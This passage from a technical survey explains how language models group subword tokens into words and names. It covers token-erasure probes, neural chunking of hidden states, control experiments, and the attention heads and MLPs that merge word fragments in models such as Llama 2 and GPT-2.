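For rarer names, the model can still get the missing tokens from the text. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names but only 19% of the random sequences, even though each of those required copying just three tokens. The model seems to find the start of a name more easily than the start of an arbitrary stretch of text. This difference is more direct evidence of a boundary than the recovery of the name itself.

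They also tried averaging the hidden states over all of a name's tokens. The name was easier to reproduce from this average than from the last token's hidden state alone, but facts about it, such as a landmark's country, were harder to derive. The average seems to retain more about how a name is written but less about what it refers to.

### Tokens that disappear at the end of a group

Feucht and colleagues found the same division while testing whether the hidden state at the end of a name encodes the name's other tokens. They expected the state at `_Wars`, for example, to encode `_Star`. They trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens. A probe p_i^(ℓ) takes the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ and scores every token in the vocabulary to predict the token at position t + i. The target is the current token when i = 0, the previous one when i = −1, and the next one when i = 1.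 They trained probes for offsets from −3 to 1 at every layer, on 428,000 tokens of varied text.

They then tested the probes on short factual statements, such as one placing Mount Passel in Antarctica, and kept only statements that the model could complete correctly. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens well into the network. At the last token of a name, their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. At `_Wars`, for example, the probes soon failed to identify either `_Star` or `_Wars`. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure.

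The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. It also appeared at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia and of names that a separate program had identified in the same articles. Llama 3 8B showed the same drop. At single-token names, the probes identified the previous token almost every time. That token lies outside the name, so the loss seems to depend on whether the previous token belongs to the same group, not just on the presence of a name.

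Token information usually fades much later. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained linear probes on a 12-layer transformer to predict the previous token over ordinary text. The probes' loss was 2.16 at layer 10 and rose to 3.98 at layer 12, so most of the information remained readable until the last two layers. Feucht and colleagues' average over ordinary text in Llama 2 fell more gradually. Kim's model is much smaller and the measures differ, but neither average shows the abrupt early drop in token information that occurs at the ends of groups.

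### Scoring a group by what fades

If erasure marks the end of a group, it should be possible to run the argument backwards and find a model's groups by looking for it. Feucht and colleagues defined a score for any sequence of tokens from position p to position q. Its main ingredient is the drop

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P_L(t, i),

where P_ℓ(t, i) is the probability that the probe for offset i gives to the correct token when it reads position t after layer ℓ. They set L to 9, so δ measures how much harder a token becomes to read between layers 1 and 9. For a sequence of n tokens, the erasure score is

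ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

where the sum covers every position t from p to q and the offsets i = −1 and i = −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. The score therefore rewards the loss of tokens inside the group and penalises the loss of tokens outside it. The separate term δ(q, 0) rewards the last token for becoming unreadable at its own position. Dividing by the number of terms makes sequences of different lengths comparable.

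Suppose a text contains *they visited Hawaii*, which Llama 2 tokenizes as `_they`, `_visited`, `_Hawai` and `i`. The score for the group `_Hawai`, `i` has five terms, and the drops in this example are invented.

| Position read | Token sought | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | `i` | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| `i` | `_Hawai` | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| `i` | `_visited` | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| `_Hawai` | `_visited` | 0.05 | −0.05 |
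| `_Hawai` | `_they` | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 1.35, and 1.35 / 5 = 0.27.

Drawing the boundary in the wrong place lowers the score. For `i` alone, the loss of `_Hawai` is subtracted, so the score is (0.8 − 0.7 − 0.1) / 3 = 0. For `_visited`, `_Hawai`, `i`, the small drops for `_visited` are now added, but the total is divided by seven terms instead of five. If the two additional terms are zero, the score is 1.65 / 7, or about 0.24.

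Feucht and colleagues then cut whole documents into groups with a greedy algorithm:

1. Score every possible sequence of neighbouring tokens, from single tokens to the whole document.
2. Sort the sequences from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and accept each sequence that doesn't overlap with one already accepted.

The four tokens in the example form ten possible sequences. If `_Hawai`, `i` has the highest score, the algorithm accepts it first and then has to reject the overlapping sequence `_visited`, `_Hawai`, `i`, even if its score is almost as high. It then divides `_they` and `_visited` into either one pair or two single tokens. Because the accepted sequences must cover every token, the algorithm also produces groups with hardly any evidence for them. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, it found *dramatic* (0.58) and *twists* (0.56), but also a group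 made up of a comma and the words *and fast whole* (0.02).

Finally, the researchers ran the algorithm on 500 documents at a time and averaged the scores of each multi-token sequence it selected more than once. They call this list an estimate of the model's implicit vocabulary, meaning the sequences the model treats as units although its tokenizer has no entry for them.

### What the method recovered

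For Llama 2, the method found about 1,800 sequences in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, compared with 29.7% for a more varied collection of texts. Entries near the top of the list include *North Dakota*, *Mediterranean* and *intermittently*, but also fragments such as *enn State* and *Sout*. The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the documents, probably in part because it excluded sequences that appeared only once.

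Recall was also sensitive to L, the layer up to which the researchers measured the drop. On Wikipedia text, recall was 1.6% with L = 9, but only 0.2–0.3% with L = 5, 13, 17 or 21. The share of recovered sequences that were real words barely changed.

The method did far worse on Llama 3. Only 5% of the sequences it found in Wikipedia and 3% of those in the varied texts were words or names. Many were phrases, such as *gold medalists* and *by per capita income*. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times larger, so fewer words need several tokens and the remaining groups may be longer expressions. This is plausible for some of the sequences, but *are brownish* and *order of the NK* aren't convincing units. Names still take several tokens in Llama 3, yet the method found almost none of them.

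The probes may be part of the problem. With 428,000 training tokens, each of Llama 2's 32,000 vocabulary entries occurs about 13 times on average, and each of Llama 3's 128,000 occurs about three times. Probabilities for rare tokens would be noisy, and the score adds up many of these probabilities.

The published scores also suggest that ψ measures more than erasure. The two terms inside a two-token group can add up to at most 2, so ψ could not exceed 0.4 if nothing changed outside the group. Yet *storm*, which is two tokens in Llama 2, has an average score of 0.716. By the formula, at least 1.58 of its total of 3.58 must have come from negative drops outside the group, so the tokens before *storm* became easier to read between layers 1 and 9. That could still mark a boundary if the first token of a new group gathers information about what precedes it. The method would be easier to interpret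 if it reported erasure and this gain in readability separately.

It is hard to say how bad these results are without a known list of the groups a model uses, as Feucht and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. A sequence that isn't a word or a name might still be a unit for the model. Erasure is clear on average over many thousands of words, but it is currently a poor guide to whether any particular sequence is a group.

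### Forgotten, or stored differently

Information described as "erased" or "forgotten" is, in the strict sense, almost certainly still there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under common conditions two different texts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state at the last token. The difference between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. Some choice of weights always separates the two texts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights avoid the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't lead into it. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two texts had the same state.

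So the final state at `astern` differs depending on whether `_n`, `ort` and `he` or three other tokens came before it. But the theorem doesn't establish how large or usable the difference is. The paper's algorithm for recovering a text needs the hidden states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation rather than missing information. Within the network, an attention head extracts information from a hidden state through a fixed linear map, so information that no linear probe can find would also be hard for a head to pass on directly. A loss of linear readability can therefore affect the network's computation even if no information has been destroyed.

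A more serious doubt is that the probes were trained on all kinds of positions, most of which aren't the end of a multi-token word or name. If the network stores `_Star` in one set of directions at ordinary positions and in another at `_Wars`, a probe that learned the usual directions would fail at `_Wars` even though the information was still there. Feucht and colleagues did check whether their probes had seen too few names. The test sequences from inside and outside names were about equally rare in the training text, and the probes worked at the first and middle tokens of names. These checks show that the probes can recognize the relevant tokens, but not that the network uses the same format at the last position. A further control would be to train probes only on the last tokens of groups. If these also failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the information can't be read linearly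 there.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that part of it survives. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built two matrices from the weights of attention heads in Llama 2 7B. One combines 80 heads that copy exact tokens, and the other combines 80 heads that copy meanings. When they multiplied the hidden state at each word's last token by the first matrix, sums that depend on spelling worked better than with the raw states. For example, *coding* − *code* + *dance* came closest to *dancing*. The second matrix worked better than the raw states for sums that depend on meaning, raising accuracy from 47% to 80% on sums such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China*, where the nearest word should be *Beijing*.

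One hidden state can thus hold both kinds of information, and what a researcher finds depends on which part of it they examine. But many of the words in these tests, such as *code*, are probably single tokens, so the result doesn't show how much spelling remains at the end of a group.

The model may not need the spelling at that position, because later layers can look up the earlier tokens at their own positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models use separate attention heads to copy individual tokens and whole words. For example, when a model is about to repeat *windowpane*, which it reads as `window`, `p` and `ane`, one type of head attends to `window`, the next token to write. The other type, called concept induction heads, attends to `ane`, the end of the word.

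To identify the second type, the researchers used prompts that contained a name twice, each time after the same random tokens. They took a head's output just before the second copy began and inserted it into a run in which the first copy was missing. Some heads raised the probability of the name's *second* token, even though the first token still came in between. The largest such effect for random token sequences was at most a third as big. These heads seem to pass on the name as a unit.

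To find out what each type of head does, the researchers replaced its outputs with average values while the model worked through lists of words. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense exactly. Without the heads that copy single tokens, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense, and when asked to copy an ordinary sentence, it paraphrased it. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, though less clear in Pythia.

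This is causal evidence that later layers use information from the end of a group, and that this information is about the meaning of the whole group rather than its sequence of tokens. It does not show that losing token information contributes to this. Erasing it might make room for the new representation, or might be a side effect of writing that representation. One could test which is true by adding the direction for `_Star` back into the state at `_Wars` after layer 9 and checking whether the model gets worse at questions about the film.

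## Recurring patterns in raw activity and what they mean

A probe looks for something researchers have chosen in advance, such as the token before a name. Researchers can also start from the activity itself, by recording hidden states over a long text and looking for states that recur. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these states are the units in which people can understand a network, and reports finding them readily in both tiny recurrent networks and the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. Explaining why a state recurs is much harder, because any network that reads the same token twice is likely to respond similarly both times.

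### The reflection hypothesis

Wu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a network's activity mirrors the regularities in the data it has learned to predict. They call this the reflection hypothesis. For example, when *cheese* occurs many times in a text, part of the activity should look much the same each time. They borrow the word "chunking" from cognitive psychology, where it means treating a recurring combination as one item.

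A chunk, in their sense, is a region that the network's activity keeps returning to. It is defined by a subset C of the neurons (here, the individual numbers in a hidden state), a typical value for each, and a radius Δ. The network is in the chunk whenever the values of those neurons, taken together, are within Δ of their typical values, and the remaining neurons can have any values.

So a chunk is a pattern, usually at a single position, and not a group of tokens. But a model that combines the tokens of a word such as *cheesecake* should reach a similar state at the end of the word every time, so grouping tokens can produce a chunk there. The erasure score also used the ends of words, but it measured which tokens had become harder to read.

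In a summary for general readers, Wu and colleagues say that a chunk should recur, predict what the model will do next, and correspond to a pattern that people can identify. The formal definition requires only recurrence, so the other two properties need separate evidence.

### Turning activity into symbols

Discrete sequence chunking is for networks with few neurons. It clusters each neuron's values separately and replaces each value with its cluster number, which turns a hidden state into a string of digits. Suppose a network has two neurons. The first neuron's values gather around −0.9, 0 and 0.8, and these clusters are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The second's gather around −0.5 and 0.6, and these are numbered 0 and 1. The state (0.78, −0.52) then becomes the string "20".

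Suppose this network reads the letters E A B C D E E A B C D E. The first row of the table shows its states. The method merges neighbouring symbols that often occur together, much as byte-pair encoding does with letters. It never merges the most frequent state, here 10, which serves as background.

| Merge | Sequence of states |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10 20 01 21 00 10 10 20 01 21 00 10 |
| 20 with 01 | 10 20-01 21 00 10 10 20-01 21 00 10 |
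| 20-01 with 21 | 10 20-01-21 00 10 10 20-01-21 00 10 |
| 20-01-21 with 00 | 10 20-01-21-00 10 10 20-01-21-00 10 |

Three merges combine the states that accompany ABCD into a single unit. The actual algorithm can merge several pairs per round, and it merges only pairs above a minimum frequency. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to finding token groups because it is the only one that joins states at successive positions. However, it isn't practical for a hidden state with thousands of numbers.

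### Averaging over a known word

For large networks, the researchers choose a word s and collect the hidden states at all its occurrences j. Population averaging computes each neuron's mean h̄ᵢ over these occurrences and keeps the neurons that always stay near it:

C(s) = {i : |hᵢⱼ − h̄ᵢ| ≤ tol for every occurrence j}.

The radius is the largest deviation among the same occurrences,

Δ = maxⱼ ‖h_C,j − h̄_C‖² / d,

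where d is the total number of neurons. The method then reports the word wherever a new state satisfies ‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ.

The table gives invented values for a network with three neurons and a tolerance of 0.2.

| Neuron | Values at three occurrences of *cheese* | Mean | In C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.7, 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

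The largest squared deviation over neurons 1 and 3 is 0.01, so Δ = 0.01 / 3, or about 0.0033. A new state (1.05, −2, 0.1) deviates by 0.0025 / 3, so it counts as *cheese* regardless of neuron 2's value. The state (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) deviates by 0.64 / 3, which is too much to count as *cheese*.

A weakness of the rule is that it selects neurons that are steady for *cheese*, whether or not they are distinctive of it. Neuron 3 would qualify even if its value were 0.1 at every word in the language. Only the choice of tolerance takes distinctiveness into account. Wu and colleagues tried 40 values, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and kept the one that best combined true positives with few false positives on the training text. Since Δ already covers the most deviant training example, the detector accepts every training occurrence of *cheese* at any tolerance, so the search only reduces false positives.

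### Learning a dictionary without labels

Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no list of words. It learns a dictionary of K vectors for one layer by minimising

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ),

where X₁ to X_M are the recorded hidden states and cos is the cosine similarity. For each hidden state, the loss considers only the dictionary entry that points most nearly in the same direction, and training turns that entry further towards it. Afterwards, researchers can describe a text as a succession of entries, one per token and layer.

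Earlier studies clustered hidden states in other ways. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used hierarchical clustering on each layer's vectors for words in context, then had people label the clusters. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) compared clusters from seven models with a large set of linguistic categories. Clusters in lower layers mostly reflected word form, such as shared affixes. Grammatical categories were clearer in middle and higher layers, and some clusters fitted no existing category well.

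*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models of program code. In early layers, many clusters consist of tokens that share a prefix, a suffix or another piece of spelling. Such clusters also occur in deeper layers, but there their tokens increasingly share a role in the program's structure too.

### What the small networks learned

The recurrent networks are the best case for the reflection hypothesis, because the researchers knew every regularity in the data. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a network with 12 hidden neurons that learned to predict the next letter. The sequence ABCD appeared at regular intervals, scattered among Es,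 or in a random mixture of Es, Fs and Gs.

In all three settings, the network's states were similar every time ABCD appeared. A lookup table from digit strings to letters identified every input in the test data correctly. In a sample table, A, B, C and D each have one state, while E has twelve. The researchers suspect that the network uses the extra states to distinguish Es in different contexts.

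The researchers next inserted states into the network to see whether the output would follow. Given the state for A and the input B, the network predicted C. This is weak evidence, since B always precedes C in these sequences and the input alone could have produced the answer. Another experiment avoids this problem. Two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then had to learn ABCDLMN. Whenever one of them reached D, the researchers replaced its state with the one that normally follows J and K, so that it predicted L instead of E. It made better predictions on the new word than the unaltered network did. The state clearly determines the output here, but the improvement is partly due to the researchers choosing the state that leads to the right letter.

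In the vocabulary CDAB, AB and ABCD, the correct prediction after AB depends on the word those letters belong to. Over ten runs with this vocabulary, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones. Their activity divided into about as many chunks as the input had words, while untrained activity divided into fewer. Training therefore seems to separate contexts that would otherwise look alike, which is a more interesting result than recurrence alone. However, the dictionaries of chunks were larger than the true vocabularies, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering may have created some of the extra entries.

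### Llama 3 and other language models

For Llama 3 8B, the researchers found the patterns for *cheese*, *cake* and *cheesecake* in one passage and tested them on another, reading the state at the last token of each word. True positive rates were high and false positive rates low in every layer, and the detectors could tell the three words apart. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues add that detection was more reliable in early layers than in later ones, probably because later layers distinguish between contexts.

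Population averaging also worked for the 100 most common English words. It also worked in the transformer T5 and in two models with other architectures, RWKV and Mamba. The researchers could read the state one or two tokens after or before a word and detect that it had just occurred or was about to occur. The patterns for *cheese* as a past, current and upcoming word differed, and the upcoming-word pattern involved fewer neurons.

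They then looked for a more abstract pattern by averaging the states at the ends of sentences in 20 very short stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting pattern appeared in new stories of this type and not in control stories, such as one about eating leftovers on the couch. But the two types also differ in vocabulary, since only the first needs words for shops and buying. Control stories with the same sentences in a different order would show whether the pattern depends on the plot.

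In another comparison, the chunk detectors outperformed features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many rarely active features. The comparison was uneven because population averaging used labelled examples of each word and could combine many neurons, while the autoencoder learned its features without labels and had to detect a word with individual features. The result supports using many neurons together, but a linear probe with the same labels would have been a better comparison.

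For the unsupervised method, Wu and colleagues gave the model sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma* and learned 2,000 dictionary entries per layer. Different commas had similar patterns in early layers and diverged in later ones, as did different adjectives. The researchers also measured how closely each entry's occurrences matched those of each part of speech over 5,000 words. The best matches were strongest in early layers but persisted to later ones. With 2,000 entries to choose from, some will match a rare category by luck. One of the clearest matches was with what the paper calls possessive nouns. The researchers' tag set has no such category, so the label probably refers to the ending *'s*, which could be a single recurring token.

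### Four explanations of a recurring pattern

A state can recur for reasons unrelated to the model treating something as a unit. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| If the pattern recurs because | one would expect |
|---|---|
| the same token recurs | a different pattern when the word has different tokens, and the same pattern for both senses of *bank* |
| the text is repetitive | detection to fail on unrelated or shuffled text |
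| the method forces clusters | equally good clusters in random or scrambled activity |
| the model uses the pattern as a unit | removing it to impair whatever depends on that unit, and little else |

More than one can be true of the same pattern, and they may apply to different layers.

### The same token again

Models with random weights can help show how much repeated tokens alone explain. They have learned nothing about language, but each token still enters them as the same vector every time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

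To score each autoencoder feature, the researchers had another language model describe what activates it, then use that description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated it. In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. When the researchers replaced a trained model's token embeddings with fresh random noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. Giving each token the same embedding every time is therefore enough to create recurring patterns that people can describe, even in a network that has learned nothing. This is a problem for the reflection hypothesis in its general form, because an untrained network also mirrors some regularities in its input.

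Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds only to one token and two bits for a feature that responds equally to four. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but it generally stayed lower in the random copies and didn't rise in this way. So repeated tokens are a poor explanation of many patterns in later layers, but remain a good one for early layers, where detokenization takes place.

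As evidence against this explanation, Wu and colleagues report that two occurrences of *cheese* with different tokens produced similar states throughout Llama 3. This is the right kind of test but an easy one to pass, because the two forms probably have similar embeddings before the first layer if they differ only in a capital letter or a preceding space. A harder test would split *cheese* into arbitrary fragments, as *Inside the LLM Word Factory* did with other words, or compare it with its French translation.

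The layers where detection works also suggest that Wu and colleagues' detector relies on individual tokens. It could detect their words in every layer, while the probe of Kaplan and colleagues could barely distinguish real words from scrambled ones in the first layers. The last token probably identifies each of Wu and colleagues' words, so a detector can succeed before the model has combined any tokens. Even *cheesecake* may be easy to distinguish from *cake* if its last token is a fragment that *cake* doesn't contain. A comparison with scrambled words that have the same endings would rule this out.

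The reverse test, in which one token has two meanings, gave a clear result only in the recurrent networks, where training created separate states for the same letters. In Llama 3, the drop in reliability at later layers may reflect a similar separation. But population averaging is a poor way to test this because it produces a single typical state per word. For *bank*, it would average the states for rivers and for money and might keep only the neurons on which they agree. A better test would be to find a pattern for each sense separately and try it on the other sense.

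### Repetitive text

The two passages about cheese and cake make detection easier than it would be in ordinary text. Both repeat the three words constantly, discuss flavours, toppings and crusts in turn, and call the combination "a match made in heaven". A detector could rely on parts of the state that reflect the passage's topic or style. Topic can't be the whole explanation, because the detector would still have to distinguish *cheese* from its neighbours. But the measured error rates may not hold for, say, a news report that mentions cheese once.

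Shuffling the words in the test passage would keep the tokens but destroy the phrases around them. If the detector still worked, it would depend mainly on the word itself. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on the recurrent networks by surrounding ABCD with random letters, and the pattern still appeared. For the dictionary from *Emma*, the obvious control is a book by another author, since a novel repeats its characters' names and its author's favourite constructions hundreds of times.

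### Clusters that the method creates

Unsupervised chunk discovery assigns every hidden state to a dictionary entry, however poor the match. A good loss doesn't prove that the states form clusters, either. For example, 4,000 hidden states with nothing in common could all be at right angles to each other in Llama 3's 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary with 2,000 entries could place each entry halfway between two states. Every state would then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest entry, although no pattern recurs. This effect shrinks as the number of states per entry grows, so the number of tokens matters as much as the similarity.

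The number of clusters is also the researcher's choice. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* used 1,000 per layer because fewer would have produced many clusters of over 1,000 tokens, and more would have produced many with fewer than five different words. That is sensible if people are going to label the clusters, but the count is no evidence of how many categories the model has.

A good control would shuffle each neuron's values independently across positions. Each neuron would keep its range of values, but combinations of neurons would recur only by chance. If the method found equally tight clusters in the shuffled data, those clusters would be artifacts of the method. Wu and colleagues report a comparison with untrained networks for their recurrent models, but not for Llama 3.

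Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that such controls are worthwhile, because a method can reproduce activity well without finding the directions that generated it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

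The same researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding one part at, or close to, its random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some parts were still trained, so the features weren't simply random. But a method can evidently score well on interpretability without having discovered the model's own features. Neural chunking is a different method and may do better, but only the same kind of test could show that.

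### A unit that the model uses

Wu and colleagues offer interventions as evidence that chunks influence the computation. In grafting, they choose one position in a prompt and set the neurons in C to their typical values for a particular word. Llama 3 normally continued the prompt "Hello, how are you doing?" with a law student's self-description, but after they grafted the pattern for *cake*, it wrote about whether cakes have to be sweet. The prompt has nothing to do with food, so the pattern carries information about cake that works outside the original passage. They tested grafting on 100 cases and found it effective for many words and types of prompt.

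That isn't yet evidence for a unit, because the output would change in this way even if the state recorded only the token. Grafting the typical state for *cake* resembles replacing a word of the prompt with *cake*, which would also lead the model to write about cake. To show that the model represents a whole word, one could graft the pattern from the end of *cheesecake* and check that the model writes about cheesecake, and that the pattern from the same final token in a different word doesn't have this effect. Exchanging *Tchaikovsky* for *Beethoven* with the Template Lens came closer to showing this, because the vectors for the names' first tokens didn't produce the same change.

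The opposite intervention, freezing, sets the neurons in C to zero. Given prompts that invite a certain word, the model then sometimes did not produce it. The selection rule is a problem again, because C can include neurons that are steady for every word. Setting those to zero might disrupt the model in general, which would also make it miss the expected word. The experiment needs to be compared with zeroing the same number of other neurons, and with zeroing the neurons for an unrelated word. It would also help to know whether the model can still write fluently about everything else.

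Results from Korznikov and colleagues show why such comparisons are needed. They also tested whether autoencoder features let researchers change one fact in a model's output without disturbing others. The restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Success at steering a model therefore doesn't show that a method has identified the parts into which the model divides its activity, since many different directions can push the output towards the same word.

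The definition of a chunk suggests a more specific test. If the model treats the whole region as one unit, small movements inside it should hardly affect later layers, while a movement of the same size across its edge should affect them a lot. The blended country names in Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat like this in the workspace layers, but not in the early ones. Nobody has yet established whether the radius Δ that population averaging finds in Llama 3 corresponds to such an edge. There is no particular reason to expect it to, since Δ depends on whichever training example lay furthest from the mean.

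## Which components combine subwords

To explain how the network produces the recurring pattern at the end of *cheesecake*, researchers have to examine the attention heads and MLPs that write to that position. Much of this work tests an account by Kaplan and colleagues, in which attention collects a word's earlier fragments at its last token and an MLP then retrieves the whole word from memory. Later experiments support these separate roles for attention and the MLP. It is less clear whether the MLP retrieves a stored word or calculates a vector from the fragments, although Busigin and Pinter consider simple retrieval ruled out in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, the most detailed study.

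### Collecting fragments and naming the word

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia and measured the attention weight from the second token to the first in Llama 2 7B. They compared this with the weight from single-token words to the preceding token. The weight was lower for the two-token words in layer 0 (the first layer) and in layers 3 to 17, but higher in layers 1 and 2. The model therefore seems to use the first token mainly in those two layers. However, an attention weight shows only where a head reads from, not what it copies or whether later layers use it.

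Kaplan and colleagues tested the MLPs with misspelled words, comparing each MLP's output with the input embeddings. The correct word tended to rank first in an MLP's output a few layers before it did in the hidden state. It ranked first in at least one MLP output in 70% of cases according to the paper's detailed results, but 85% according to its introduction. They concluded that the model retrieves words from its MLP weights.

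They then tested whether these updates matter. They split words such as *eating* into `eat` and `ing`, found the MLP outputs at `ing` that corresponded to the whole word, and set them to zero. This affected only about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32. The share of words the hidden state matched fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference.

This test is partly circular. The researchers removed updates that pointed towards the embedding of *eating* and then checked whether the hidden state still pointed there, so the score would fall even if the model didn't use those updates. To avoid this problem, a second experiment tested whether the model could give the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with the split names, 74% after they zeroed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they zeroed the outputs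 that named the country.

The updates evidently matter for answering the question, but random layers are a weak control because some layers may matter more than others whatever the country. Zeroing the layers selected for a different country would have been a better control. Neither experiment distinguishes retrieval from calculation, because an MLP that calculated a vector for *eating* from `eat` and `ing` would produce the same kind of update.

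### Heads that link parts of a word

Attention heads called subword merging heads could combine subwords. Through such a head, later fragments of a word take in information from earlier fragments of the same word. The definition excludes heads that simply read from the previous token, which would link *the* to *cat* as readily as `po` to `or`. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), Correia and colleagues first found merging heads in translation models in 2019. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) then identified them in a language model. They were in the lower layers and among the most important heads there, but only at the later fragments of words. Lad and colleagues, who call them subjoiner heads, give head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B as an example.

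*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a blog post from an introductory AI safety course, describes a small experiment that zeroed the output of one first-layer head in Llama 3.2 1B. This changed the model's definition of the misspelling *comptuer* from a computer to a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Zeroing the head had no noticeable effect on correctly spelled text. On a set of words with their first two letters swapped, no other head had a comparable effect on the model's ability to correct the spelling.

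The author also applied the logit lens to the head's output. The lens rarely showed the previous fragment, but it often showed words beginning with that fragment's last letter. When *weather* became `ew` and `ather`, for example, the candidates at `ather` included *Weld*, *wrap* and *wallet*. The head may pass on some information about spelling, but the post examined only one small model, and the logit lens is unreliable this early in the model.

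### Finding the heads from the weights alone

Kamoda and colleagues looked for heads that link fragments in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. Each head gives a score to every pair of positions i and j, and a standard function turns the scores for position i into attention weights. After some rearranging of the model's weights, the score in the first layer is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ, where xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) / σᵢ.

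Here W and b are fixed for each head, and σᵢ is the scale factor from normalization. Each x is a token embedding plus a position vector, so multiplying out the formula gives six terms. The table omits the scale factors.

| Term | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢ W eⱼᵀ | Both tokens | Favours particular pairs of tokens |
| pᵢ W pⱼᵀ | Both positions | Favours nearby positions, in a wavy pattern |
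| b pⱼᵀ | Earlier position | Rises steadily towards the current position |
| b eⱼᵀ | Earlier token | Favours rare tokens in several heads |
| pᵢ W eⱼᵀ and eᵢ W pⱼᵀ | One token and one position | Little effect |

The pair term is the most relevant to grouping. The researchers fixed the current token as `iens` and calculated the term for each of the 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In head 7, `_sap` scored highest and `Al` came second, which would make *sapiens* and *Aliens*. With `_Jackson` as the current token, the top three were `_Peter`, `_Jesse` and `_Michael`. Head 1 instead gave its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens, so it would link `iens` to another `iens`.

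A comparison of all 12 heads tested whether each head's scores were high for pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40. But common pairs aren't always units. A head that links *of* to *the* would also do well on this measure, so a high result shows only that a head is suited to linking fragments.

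The two terms that depend only on position together concentrate attention on the nearest tokens. When the researchers tested this on real text, head 7 behaved as predicted, but head 1 attended mainly to its own position because the pull towards identical tokens outweighed the effect of distance. GPT-2 had therefore learned to favour nearby tokens even though nothing in its design requires it. But Kamoda and colleagues point out that a word with its own token doesn't need to be combined with the token before it, and their analysis doesn't explain what turns the mechanism off in such cases. It also covers only where first-layer heads attend, not what the network does with the information.

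### Measuring whether a word has been put together

Busigin and Pinter intervened on both attention and the MLPs, mainly in Llama 2 7B. To judge whether the model had combined the fragments of an artificially split word, they used canonicity, the similarity to the unsplit word's state near the end of the network:

canonicity = cos(h₃₀(last fragment of the split word), h₃₀(the same word as one token)).

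The table shows how much canonicity can differ between two splits of the same word. The last column gives the KL divergence between the next-token predictions after the split word and after the whole word.

| Word | Split | Canonicity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *shown* | `_sh`, `own` | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| *shown* | `_show`, `n` | 0.29 | 4.51 |
| *median* | `_med`, `ian` | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| *median* | `_media`, `n` | 0.26 | 5.85 |
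| *gender* | `_g`, `ender` | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| *gender* | `_ge`, `nder` | 0.36 | 3.85 |

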